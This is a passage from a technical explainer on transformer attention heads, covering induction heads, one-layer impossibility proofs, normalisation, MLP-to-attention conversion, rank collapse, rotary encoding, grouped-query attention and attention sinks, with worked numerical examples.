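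Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of their disagreement with earlier work to the choice of measure. When they used Olsson and colleagues' loss difference, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Induction heads can therefore explain why later tokens are easier to predict, even if they don't explain how a model learns a task from examples.

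Induction heads may still help during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none had changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) discouraged copying from the start of training by masking selected positions. The models copied repeated sequences less well but still learned to do more abstract tasks in context, without the usual abrupt change in loss. Apparently, models don't need to become good at copying before they can develop those abilities.

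The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with models that gain layers during training and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Removing a large enough share of induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In all three types, removing function-vector heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

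### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at a position depends only on the token there and its position, so a head's attention score for B does not depend on whether A came before it. Without position information, the model makes the same prediction after A B C A as after A C B A, although induction predicts B in the first case and C in the second.

Position information lets a one-layer model distinguish those two texts, so a general proof has to allow for it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task as returning the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the present token. If there is no earlier occurrence, the model must return a special symbol. They prove that a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision can solve the task for texts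 of length n only if

hmp = Ω(n)

So hmp must grow at least in proportion to n. The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a list of k bits, f_1 to f_k. Bob has an index i* and wants to know the bit f_{i*}. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know i*. She must send at least k bits, because with fewer, two different lists would produce the same message and Bob could not tell them apart.

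Suppose they both have a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They could use it as follows.

1. They construct the text e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?, in which Alice supplies the f tokens and Bob the e tokens. Bob sets e_i* to "?" and his other tokens to 0. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The earlier "?" is followed by 0, so the correct output at the end is Bob's bit.
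2. At the last position, each head computes a weighted average, which is one sum over the text divided by another. Each term depends only on one source and the final "?", so Alice can add up the terms for her tokens without knowing Bob's.
3. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of the sum of her exponentials. Rounding each number to a multiple of p bits gives a message of Chmp bits, for some constant C.
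4. Bob adds the terms for his own tokens, finishes the computation and reads off the bit.

Alice must send at least k bits, so Chmp is at least k = (n − 1)/2. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can copy each e token into the position after it. The keys at Alice's positions then depend on Bob's tokens, so she can't compute her share of the sums.

The theorem allows any functions for the queries, keys, values, input encoding and output decoding, so adding an MLP after the attention layer would not help. The definition has no causal mask, but the proof uses only the last position, which can attend to the whole text even with one.

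The theorem doesn't exclude a one-layer solution for a model of ordinary size, such as one with 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, reading a text of 2,047 tokens. In this case k is 1,023, while hmp is 12,288 even if we count only the 64 dimensions of each head as m. The evidence that one-layer models like this don't learn induction comes from training them, as Olsson and colleagues did.

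### What two layers can represent

A two-layer transformer needs far less. According to Sanford and colleagues, if the vocabulary has at most n tokens, it can solve the task with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and a precision that grows only with log n, which is exponentially smaller than n.

The basic induction head doesn't need MLP layers either. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each are enough. The first layer can attend by position alone, and the second can compare tokens without position information. The hand-built pair works the same way, but its vectors need two entries for every token in the vocabulary, or 100,000 entries for 50,000 tokens. A model with that vocabulary and vectors of length 768 can't keep all its token embeddings at right angles to each other, so its matches are less exact.

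In a harder version of the task, called a conditional k-gram model, the transformer matches the last k tokens and returns how often each token followed that sequence earlier in the text. For k = 1, the hand-built head approaches this result as the matching score grows, since it divides its attention equally among all earlier matches. Earlier constructions for any k used either two layers with k heads or three layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough.

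The construction stores the last k tokens in one vector, weighting them by powers of three to preserve their order. For k = 2, the last two tokens A B become (3e_A + e_B)/4, where e_A and e_B are one-hot vectors. At each source, the model also stores the two preceding tokens in this form. The second-layer head scores each source by the cosine of the angle between the two stored vectors. A source that follows A B scores 1, while one that follows B A scores 0.6. Multiplying these scores by a large constant makes the softmax give nearly all its weight to exact matches. The construction uses MLP layers and layer normalisation, so it doesn't show that an attention-only transformer of the same depth and width could do this.

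The existence of suitable weights also does not show that training will find them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent learns an induction head, but the proof covers only k = 1 and a simplified model. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, also used a minimal task and a modified two-layer architecture. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

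## What the definition leaves out: MLP layers, normalisation and biases

The formulas in the earlier sections omit biases, layer normalisation and MLP layers. Researchers can add biases back with almost no extra work. Normalisation makes paths through a model harder to compare, and MLP layers prevent the path expansion.

### Biases

Many models add a learned constant vector after a matrix multiplication, so a query is W_Q x_i + b_Q instead of W_Q x_i. Elhage and colleagues ignore these biases because a model without them can do the same computation. Append an entry of 1 to every vector and append b_Q to W_Q as an extra column:

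[W_Q b_Q] · (x_i, 1) = W_Q x_i + b_Q

Ahmad and colleagues write out the enlarged matrices for heads and MLP layers. With column vectors, the QK matrix gains one row and one column:

[[W_Qᵀ W_K, W_Qᵀ b_K], [b_Qᵀ W_K, b_Qᵀ b_K]]

Each entry in the right-hand column adds the same amount to every score in a row, so the softmax cancels it and the key bias has no effect. The query bias contributes b_Qᵀ W_K x_j, which raises the scores of some sources relative to others at every destination. In the three-token example, a query bias of ln 2 raises the query at position 2 from 0 to ln 2, and the weights there change from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3.

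Because the attention weights sum to one, a value bias adds the same vector, W_O b_V, to the head's output at every position, whatever the attention pattern. The layer also has a single output bias, which Ahmad and colleagues divide equally among the heads. Any other division would give the same model but different enlarged OV matrices, and so different singular directions.

According to Elhage and colleagues, biases in an attention-only model mostly end up as biases on the logits. The exceptions are query biases, and constants from one layer that enter the next layer's queries and act like query biases.

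### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation keeps the vectors that a layer reads at a similar scale, which makes training easier. Write x̄ for the mean of a vector's entries and ρ(x) for their standard deviation. With learned vectors γ and β, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry,

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄) / ρ(x) + β

The models that Elhage and colleagues trained apply this function each time a layer reads from the residual stream. Most of it folds into the matrix W that comes next. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix P, and multiplying by γ is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, so

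W · LN(x) = (W diag(γ) P) x / ρ(x) + W β

The matrix in brackets is constant and W β is a bias. Only the division by ρ(x) depends on the input. Write ρ_i for the value at position i. With folded matrices and without biases, a head's scores and messages become

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (ρ_i ρ_j √d_head)  message from j = W_OV x_j / ρ_j

These divisors make it harder to compare routes. In a two-layer model, the contribution of each route to the logits at position i has the following divisors, where the superscript gives the layer that reads the vector:

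| Route | Divisors |
|---|---|
| Direct path | ρ_i^(final) |
| First-layer head, from j | ρ_j^(1) and ρ_i^(final) |
| Second-layer head, from j | ρ_j^(2) and ρ_i^(final) |
| Virtual head, from m through j | ρ_m^(1), ρ_j^(2) and ρ_i^(final) |

The final divisor is the same for every route to position i, so it scales their contributions equally. The other divisors vary with the route and the text. Suppose a first-layer head and a virtual head read the same source, and would each add 3 to a logit if we ignored ρ^(2). If ρ^(2) is 3 at the intermediate position, the virtual head adds only 1. We can't work this out from the weights alone, and Elhage and colleagues warn that virtual heads built from different layers are not easy to compare.

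We can record the normalisation divisors for one text and hold them fixed, as with attention patterns. The contributions then add up exactly, but we can't use them to predict what happens when the input changes. A simple form of normalisation divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). With the divisor fixed at 5, the part (0, 4) contributes nothing to the first entry. But if we remove that part and normalise again, the first entry rises from 0.6 to 1.

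The problem disappears in the first layer of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, because the vectors there are token embeddings without position information. They normalised each column of W_E before computing their skip-trigram tables. They also suggested training models with batch normalisation, which uses a fixed mean and variance after training and therefore folds completely into the neighbouring weights.

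### MLP layers

An MLP layer multiplies each position's residual stream vector by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix, W_out. Each entry of the vector between the two multiplications corresponds to one neuron. A layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream vector has entries, so it usually has 3,072 neurons in a model with d_model = 768.

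The two matrices then hold 4,718,592 weights, twice as many as the layer's 12 attention heads hold. This is why Elhage and colleagues say that MLP layers make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. That fraction leaves out the embeddings, which are a large share of a small model's parameters. In a model with 12 layers of this width, a vocabulary of 50,000 and separate W_E and W_U, the MLP share is 35%. Elhage and colleagues expected that they could explain less than a third of a large model without its MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with those layers.

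The path expansion still works as far as the neuron inputs. In a one-layer model where the MLP layer follows the heads, the inputs at position i are

z_i = W_in W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij^h W_in W_OV^h W_E t_j

The inputs to the MLP neurons follow the same formula as the logits of a one-layer attention-only model, with W_in in place of W_U. The matrix W_in W_E gives the current token's effect on each neuron, and W_in W_OV^h W_E gives the effect of a token that head h attends to. The computation is linear again after the nonlinearity, and W_U W_out gives each active neuron's effect on each logit.

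The expansion fails between the two linear stretches. In the three-token example, we can add a neuron whose input is the second entry of the vector minus the first. The neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Route to the neuron at position 3 | Contribution to its input | ReLU of that contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path from c | 0 | 0 |
| Head, source a | −1/7 | 0 |
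| Head, source b | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Head, source c | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1/7 | 2/7 |

The neuron's output is 1/7, the ReLU of the summed input. Applying the ReLU to each route's input separately and adding the results gives 2/7, so we can't divide the output among the routes this way. In deeper models, later MLP layers take the outputs of earlier ones as part of their input, and the expansion stops again at each MLP layer.

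Elhage and colleagues had hoped to get past this point by interpreting neurons, as researchers had done in vision models. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons can be meaningful in a way that single entries of the residual stream are not. But they found it hard to form hypotheses about most neurons, except those about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a February 2023 update, they cited work by Black and colleagues as significant evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

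### Writing a neuron as an attention head

Huben and Morris prove that some MLP layers are sums of attention heads in disguise. Their theorem applies to neurons that use SiLU, defined as

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A softmax over the scores (z, 0) gives the first item a weight of exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1), which equals σ(z). If the first item has value z and the second has value 0, the weighted sum is z · σ(z).

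To build this into a transformer, Huben and Morris add one token to the text and one entry to every vector. The new entry is 1 for the extra token and 0 for ordinary tokens, and the extra token's other entries are all 0. A neuron with input weights w and output weights u has input z = w · x_i at position i. The corresponding head has d_head = 1 and works as follows.

1. The query at position i is z.
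2. The key is minus the extra entry, which is −1 for the extra token and 0 for ordinary tokens.
3. The value is w · x_j, which is z for the position itself and 0 for the extra token.
4. A special mask lets each ordinary token attend only to itself and the extra token. The extra token attends only to itself.
5. The head multiplies the weighted sum by u and adds the result to the residual stream.

At position i, the attention score is 0 for that position and −z for the extra token. Scores of z and 0 would give the same weights, because subtracting z from both doesn't change the softmax. The head therefore gives position i a weight of σ(z).

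| Neuron input z | Weight on itself | Weight on the extra token | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 3.928 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | −0.269 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | −0.072 |

(The informal explanation in the paper swaps the two weights, but the proof is correct.)

The match is exact for SiLU. GeLU, a common alternative, is close to SiLU(1.702z)/1.702, with a maximum error of 0.0203. ReLU is close to SiLU(kz)/k for large k, with a maximum error of 0.2785/k, so k = 100 brings the error below 0.003. These maximum errors are for a single neuron, and the theorem doesn't bound how errors accumulate over thousands of neurons and many layers.

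Each neuron needs its own head, so a layer with d_model = 768 needs 3,072 extra heads beside its original 12. For GPT-3, which has 96 heads per layer, Huben and Morris count 49,152 extra heads per layer. The number of stored parameters hardly changes, because the query and value use the same vector w and all the new heads have the same W_K. Computation would become less efficient, because a program that fills in the whole attention pattern for a text of 2,048 tokens would compute about 4.2 million scores per head and use only 4,097.

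### The extra token and the causal mask

Huben and Morris put the extra token at the end of the text, so every ordinary token has to attend to a later position, which a causal mask blocks. They claim that the converted model can still use the standard mask because a head's weights can imitate any other mask. But their method can only block more positions. It can't restore attention to the extra token, which the causal mask has already blocked. Their misprinted version of the causal mask would allow this attention, which may be why the problem is easy to miss.

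Putting the extra token first solves this. For a text of three tokens, the permitted sources are:

| Destination | Extra token last | Extra token first |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | Itself and a later position | Itself and an earlier position |
| Token 2 | Itself and a later position | Itself and an earlier position |
| Token 3 | Itself and a later position | Itself and an earlier position |
| Extra token | Itself | Itself |

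All the sources in the right-hand column satisfy j ≤ i, so the special mask is now a restriction of the causal one. The original heads also need a restricted mask so that they ignore the extra token. Otherwise, that token would have a score of 0 and a value of zero in each head, which would turn the head's softmax into the softmax-1 described earlier.

Imitating the special mask with weights requires longer queries and keys, which the theorem's "internal dimension 1" doesn't account for. The method described earlier adds a large number Ω to every permitted score, so W_QK must contain a copy of the mask. The special mask has full rank because every diagonal entry is 1 and every entry above the diagonal is 0. For 2,048 tokens and the extra one, queries and keys would need 2,050 entries instead of one.

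Huben and Morris also estimate that an Ω of about 1.6 billion would be enough for GPT-2. They use 8 for the size of W_QK, although their own bound is 64, which would raise the estimate to about 13 billion. Even 1.6 billion is impractical because neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size are 128 apart, so adding Ω to a score would erase nearly all the differences the head needs. A program can avoid these problems by applying the special mask directly.

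### The extra entry and normalisation

To convert a whole transformer, Huben and Morris assume that normalising a vector with the extra entry gives the same result as normalising the original vector and then appending the entry. This assumption fails if ordinary layer normalisation includes the extra entry.

Suppose an ordinary token has the vector (3, 1), with γ = 1 and β = 0. The mean of its entries is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalisation gives (1, −1). With the extra entry, the vector is (3, 1, 0) and normalisation gives about (1.34, −0.27, −1.07). The ordinary entries have changed by different amounts, and the extra entry is no longer 0. The extra token also changes, from (0, 0, 1) to about (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), so its value in a later head may not be zero.

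The proof therefore needs a normalisation step that treats the extra entry separately. This step also has to skip the extra token, whose ordinary entries are all zero, because their standard deviation is zero and adding β would make them nonzero.

RMSNorm, a variant that many language models use, allows an exact repair. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and doesn't subtract the mean or add β, so zeros remain zeros. With 768 ordinary entries, including the extra entry makes the normalised ordinary entries too large by a factor of √(769/768), and turns the extra token's 1 into √769. Both factors are constants, so the learned multipliers γ can cancel them. (This ignores the tiny constant that programs add to avoid division by zero.)

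### Why the new heads are no easier to read

Huben and Morris hope that researchers can now apply methods developed for attention heads to MLP layers. Algebraically, the path expansion can continue through what used to be an MLP layer, because fixing the attention patterns makes every weight σ(z) a constant and the new heads linear.

But the new heads contain no information that the neurons lacked. Each head can attend only to its own position and an empty token, so its attention pattern shows only how active the neuron is. Its OV matrix, the column u times the row w, contains the neuron's input and output weights. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, so does the head that replaces it.

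The number of routes also becomes unmanageable. A layer of 12 heads followed by an MLP layer offers 13 × 3,073 = 39,949 choices, and 12 such pairs give about 10⁵⁵ routes, compared with 23 trillion for the heads alone. Huben and Morris acknowledge that scale is the main obstacle. In GPT-3, MLP layers have twice as many parameters as attention layers, but are about 500 times as large when measured in heads.

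The theorem also shows that an attention-only transformer could in principle match an ordinary one. Huben and Morris leave open whether such a model would be competitive in training or speed.

### Rank collapse

The conversion depends on residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The new heads write 0 in the extra entry, so without these connections the extra token would lose its 1 after one layer. Residual connections also protect against rank collapse. Dong and colleagues proved that without them, the token vectors in stacked attention layers converge to a single vector.

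Their proof measures how far the vectors are from being identical. Call this distance r. For small enough weights and inputs, each layer of unmasked attention reduces it at least as fast as

r_new ≤ c r³

where c depends on the weights and the number of heads. With c = 1 and a starting distance of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 0.00000001. The fall is so steep because similar vectors have similar queries, and similar queries produce similar attention weights. Each layer therefore averages vectors that are already alike, using weights that are also becoming alike.

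A causal mask prevents the attention weights at different positions from becoming identical. Suppose two positions have equal attention scores and the value and output matrices leave vectors unchanged. With the mask, position 1 keeps its own vector and position 2 moves halfway towards it, so the distance between them halves in each layer. Without it, both positions would receive the same average and their vectors would be identical after one layer.

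Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, prove that collapse under a causal mask is still at least exponential, provided the weights satisfy certain bounds. It also occurs under many sparse masks, as long as some token can reach every position directly or through others. Their bound is

distance after t layers ≤ C (1 − ε^r)^(t/r)

Here ε is a lower bound on the permitted attention weights, C is a constant, and r is now the number of steps it takes information to reach the furthest position. For a causal mask, r is 1. If each token can attend only to itself and the token before it, r is 127 for a text of 128 tokens, and the bound falls much more slowly.

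### Whether normalisation prevents collapse

Dong and colleagues stated that layer normalisation "plays no role" in rank collapse, because the value matrix could absorb its scaling. Wu and colleagues point out that the matrix can't do this, because normalisation divides each position's vector by its own number, while the same value matrix applies to all positions.

They then give a two-position example in which normalisation prevents collapse. The queries and keys are zero, so position 2 always gives itself and position 1 equal weight. In each layer, the value matrix adds twice a vector's first entry to its second, and normalisation restores every vector to length 1. Suppose position 1 has settled at (0, 1) and position 2 starts at (−0.6, −0.8). Position 2 is at about (−0.51, −0.86) after one layer and (−0.50, −0.86) after two. It converges to about (−0.5, −0.87), where the value matrix cancels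 the pull from position 1 and normalisation undoes the shrinking caused by averaging.

This outcome depends on the weights and the starting vectors. Wu and colleagues prove that collapse can occur even with normalisation if every value matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects vectors. With a causal mask, such matrices lead to collapse if no two starting vectors have a negative dot product.

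In experiments on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens, adding normalisation alone stopped the collapse in randomly initialised networks. The trained models, including GPT-2, kept vectors of full rank, but these vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions in later layers. Full rank therefore does little to ensure that a head can distinguish the vectors. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are linearly independent but so similar that they would be hard for a head to distinguish.

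This limits the result in Cirrincione's *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) that layer normalisation leaves rank unchanged under mild conditions. That result is compatible with the one from Wu and colleagues, who measure distance rather than rank.

### Residual connections and the role of MLP layers

When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT and two related models, the vectors collapsed rapidly. Keeping the MLP layers did not appear to help, although the researchers cautioned that removing the residual connections had given those layers inputs unlike any in training. In theory, MLP layers can slow collapse by magnifying small differences between vectors.

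They also tested trained models on three small tasks using only routes of a given length. Routes through one head gave over 80% accuracy in labelling on a memorisation task, where guessing would give 50%, while long routes did little better than chance. This supports their view that deep attention networks rely mainly on short routes.

The protection from residual connections depends on where the model normalises. The original transformer normalises after adding a layer's output to its input (Post-Norm), which also shrinks the direct path in every layer. If each layer adds a vector as long as its input and at right angles to it, normalisation divides the sum by √2, and after 48 layers the original vector has shrunk by a factor of about 17 million. If the model instead normalises only what each layer reads, and each layer adds a vector of the original length at right angles to the rest, the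 stream grows to seven times its original length after 48 layers. The final normalisation then shrinks the original vector by a factor of only seven.

*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) reports 48-layer Post-Norm training runs that did collapse. Gradients vanished in the models' earlier layers, which would help explain why training didn't reverse the collapse. According to the paper's theory, which relies on approximations, causal attention makes tokens more alike at the start of training, and the size of this effect depends on how much attention output each layer adds.

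Cirrincione argues that residual connections generally prevent collapse without MLP layers, but the supporting theorem is weak. It covers "almost every" input whose vectors have less than full rank, but such inputs already have measure zero among all inputs, so the theorem as stated excludes nothing. Residual connections also can't reverse a complete collapse. If every position holds the same vector, each head writes the same output at every position, so the vectors remain identical after those outputs are added.

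An attention head can use W_OV to produce directions outside the span of the original embeddings. In the three-token example, the head at position 1 reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1). This contradicts Cirrincione, who says that attention cannot produce such directions and that doing so is the irreplaceable function of MLP layers.

Attention cannot compute a nonlinear function of one position's vector alone. At position 1 of a causal model, a head's output is always W_OV x_1. Without normalisation, an attention-only model of any depth therefore applies a single fixed matrix to the first token's embedding. An MLP layer can apply a nonlinear function there. Attention can do the same for the first text token if the extra token of Huben and Morris is placed before it, because the softmax then divides attention between two positions.

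## Applying the definition to current language models

Many current language models change the basic formula for an attention head. The changes can affect the attention score, which matrices belong to each head, or how much the head adds to the residual stream. Each change leaves part of the W_QK and W_OV analysis intact and complicates the rest.

### Rotary position encoding

Rotary position encoding, as described earlier, rotates pairs of query and key entries by angles that depend on position. Pair m turns through an angle of tω_m at position t, and the speeds ω_m range from fast to very slow. If R_t is the combined rotation for position t, the dot product becomes

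(R_i q_i)ᵀ (R_j k_j) = q_iᵀ R_iᵀ R_j k_j = q_iᵀ R_{j−i} k_j

Turning back by i steps and forward by j steps is the same as turning by j − i steps, so positions affect the score only through their distance. Substituting q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j gives one QK matrix for each distance Δ = i − j:

W_QK(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R_{−Δ} W_K

A head can use this to attend to the previous token without any position information in the residual stream. Suppose d_head is 2, the rotation is 60° per position, every key is (1, 0) and every query is (1/2, −√3/2). The query points where a key from one position back ends up after its rotation, so the dot product is highest there:

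| Distance from destination to source | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With one pair, these values repeat every six positions. A head with 64 entries has 32 pairs that rotate at different speeds, so it can distinguish many more distances.

Because a rotation is invertible, all the matrices in the family read the same directions in the destination's vector and the same directions in the source's vector. Distance changes only how the head matches the destination directions with the source directions.

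Methods designed for a single W_QK are hard to apply to a family of matrices. Franco and colleagues keep a single W_QK by moving the rotations, and any biases, into the token vectors. If W_K has full rank, there is always a modified vector whose key equals the rotated key of the original. This leaves every score unchanged, but the modified vectors now depend on position.

Rotary encoding does not affect W_OV, so a source with a given attention weight sends the same message from any distance, and the tensor form A ⊗ W_OV still holds. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) rotate the values too and then undo the destination's rotation, so the message from position j to position i becomes W_O R_{j−i} W_V x_j. The OV matrix then also depends on distance, and the head no longer separates into one attention pattern and one matrix. They note that DeepSeek-V4 arrived at the same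 operation for a different reason. Its keys and values share one compressed form, so rotating the keys also rotates the values, and the model has to reverse that rotation at the output.

García-Castellanos and colleagues trained models with 354 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. The table gives perplexity at that length and at longer ones, with and without YaRN, a method that rescales the slow rotations after training.

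| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 15.64 | 293.24 | 1,630.72 |
| Rotary, values rotated too | 15.52 | 133.68 | 583.84 |
| Rotary with YaRN | 15.64 | 16.05 | 270.98 |
| Values rotated too, with YaRN | 15.52 | 15.78 | 124.82 |

The formula for W_QK(Δ) defines a matrix for every distance, but training shapes the head's behaviour only at distances that occur in training. The ordinary rotary model was almost useless at twice the training length without rescaling.

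### Grouped-query attention

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head h keeps its own W_Q and W_O but uses the W_K and W_V of its group g:

W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)ᵀ W_K^g  W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^g

The main purpose of sharing keys and values between heads is to save memory during generation. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline with 32 query heads, 4 key-value heads and a d_head of 128. Its cache holds 1,024 numbers per position in each layer, compared with 8,192 if every head had its own keys and values.

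Each head still has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, so the path expansion works as before. But the eight heads in a group share a key matrix and a value matrix, so they all use the same set of at most 128 directions to score sources and another set of at most 128 to form their messages. Their query and output matrices differ. If two heads in a group have the same attention pattern, their joint effect is (W_O^1 + W_O^2) W_V^g, which has rank at most 128, whereas two heads with separate value matrices could reach rank 256.

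Sharing also matters for experiments. Changing a key or value vector affects every head in the group, whereas changing a query affects only one.

### Normalised queries and keys

Some models normalise each query and key before taking the dot product. With root-mean-square normalisation, and leaving out learned multipliers and rotations, the score is

s_ij = √d_head · x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (‖W_Q x_i‖ ‖W_K x_j‖)

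When queries and keys are RMS-normalized without learned multipliers, the scaled attention score is √d_head times the cosine of the angle between them. For d_head = 64, scores lie between −8 and 8, though learned multipliers can widen that range. Limiting the scores helps keep the softmax from saturating.

The numerator is still the bilinear form, but W_QK no longer determines the score by itself, because the score also depends on the lengths of the query and key, which depend on W_Q and W_K separately. The query's length is the same for every source in a row, so dividing by it makes the whole row sharper or flatter. The key's length varies from source to source, so dividing by it can change their order, and a source no longer gets more attention because its key is long.

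As with layer normalisation, we can split the score exactly by holding the lengths fixed for one text, but this doesn't let us predict the effect of a change. The freedom in choosing W_Q and W_K also changes. Doubling W_Q alone now has no effect, but a matrix M that stretches queries and keys unequally would change their lengths and therefore the scores.

### Sliding windows

A head with a sliding window of w positions reads only the destination and the w − 1 positions before it:

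h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, for j from max(1, i − w + 1) to i

García-Castellanos and colleagues write N(i) for the set of positions visible to position i, which may be every earlier position, a window or a sparser selection. The softmax runs over N(i), so the weights still sum to one, and the rest of the definition stays the same.

Information can still travel further than the window by passing through several layers. With a window of 256, one layer reaches back 255 positions and 12 layers reach back up to 3,060. But a single head cannot copy from outside its window, so an induction head in a windowed layer works only for recent repetitions.

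The window also prevents later positions from attending to the first token once the text is longer than w. Many heads in models with full attention rely on that token.

### Why heads attend to the first token

Qiu and colleagues found that their baseline model gives the first token 46.7% of its attention when averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) identifies this baseline as the model with 15 billion parameters.

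The usual explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to puts its weight on a position with a small value vector. The causal mask cannot be the whole reason, because *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists models without a causal mask, such as BERT, among those with attention sinks.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) examined how the first token attracts so much attention. The token's key and value vectors have much smaller norms than those of other tokens, but its key produces high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. The paper therefore describes the key as a bias.

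The formula shows what such a bias can do. If every text begins with the same start token, k_1 is a constant vector, and the sink's score q_i · k_1 / √d_head depends only on the destination. Suppose also that v_1 is zero. The head's result is then

r_i = Σ_{j = 2}^{i} exp(s_ij) v_j / (exp(s_i1) + Σ_{j = 2}^{i} exp(s_ij))

The first token contributes nothing to the numerator and affects only the denominator, so the head can reduce its output at position i by raising s_i1. It has learned to do this when its output is not useful at that position.

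This also explains an earlier finding, described in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, that a model generating a long stream of text collapses when the first few tokens are removed from its cache. If the sink had 90% of a head's attention weight, the remaining weights must grow tenfold to sum to one again, so a head that was nearly off writes ten times as much. A switched-off head also mixes less information between positions, which may help a deep model keep the vectors at those positions distinct.

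*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reliance on attention sinks is concentrated in specialised heads, often in highly redundant parts of the network. It examines whether one can remove those heads but keep the start token, since other heads may still depend on it.

### Changing the denominator or adding a gate

If a sink is a makeshift off switch, a model could have a proper one. One remedy adds a term to the softmax denominator that belongs to no token:

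A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(s_im))

Setting b to 0 gives the softmax-1 described earlier, and making b a learned number for each head lets training set the threshold. Unlike the score of a real sink, b is the same at every destination. This may be one reason sinks persist after the change. *Softpick* (2025) compared sink rates, meaning the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a cutoff, and found that softmax-1 had about half the rate of ordinary softmax.

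*Softpick* replaces softmax with a rectified function that can give weights of exactly zero. In its 340-million-parameter models, heads that had attended almost entirely to the start token either responded only to particular trigger tokens or shut off completely.

Qiu and colleagues instead multiply each head's result by a gate. A sigmoid computes the gate from the destination's vector, using a learned matrix W_G:

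g_i = σ(W_G x_i)  h(x)_i = W_O (g_i ⊙ r_i) = Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij W_O diag(g_i) W_V x_j

If the gate is a single number for each head, it scales row i of the attention pattern, which then sums to g_i instead of one. If the gate has one entry for each entry of r_i, the OV matrix becomes W_O diag(g_i) W_V, which varies by destination, so the weights alone no longer determine a single OV matrix for the head. We can freeze the gates for a given text, as we do with attention patterns. An earlier head's output can also affect a later head's gate, which adds a fourth kind of composition to query, key and value composition.

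The researchers compared more than 30 variants. The results below are for models with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Change to the baseline | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 4 | 50 | 5.979 | 59.78 |
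| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Gate on each entry of the values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| One gate per head on the result | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on each entry of the result | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |

Gating the result reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Sinks are therefore not essential to a good language model. Gating also has a second effect, so the better perplexity doesn't show that sinks were harmful. Qiu and colleagues point out that W_V and W_O normally combine into one low-rank linear map, and a gate between them makes that map nonlinear. They attribute the gains to both effects. They also report that the Qwen3-Next models use gates on head outputs.

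The table shows how these changes affect one head at position 3 of the three-token example, with exp(b) = 2 for the extra term and a gate of 1/2. It omits rotary encoding, which needs query vectors with at least two entries.

| Version of the head | Effective weights on sources 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Basic definition | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | (−2/7, −1/7) |
| Normalised queries and keys | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (0, 0) |
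| Window of two positions | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | (−2/3, −1/3) |
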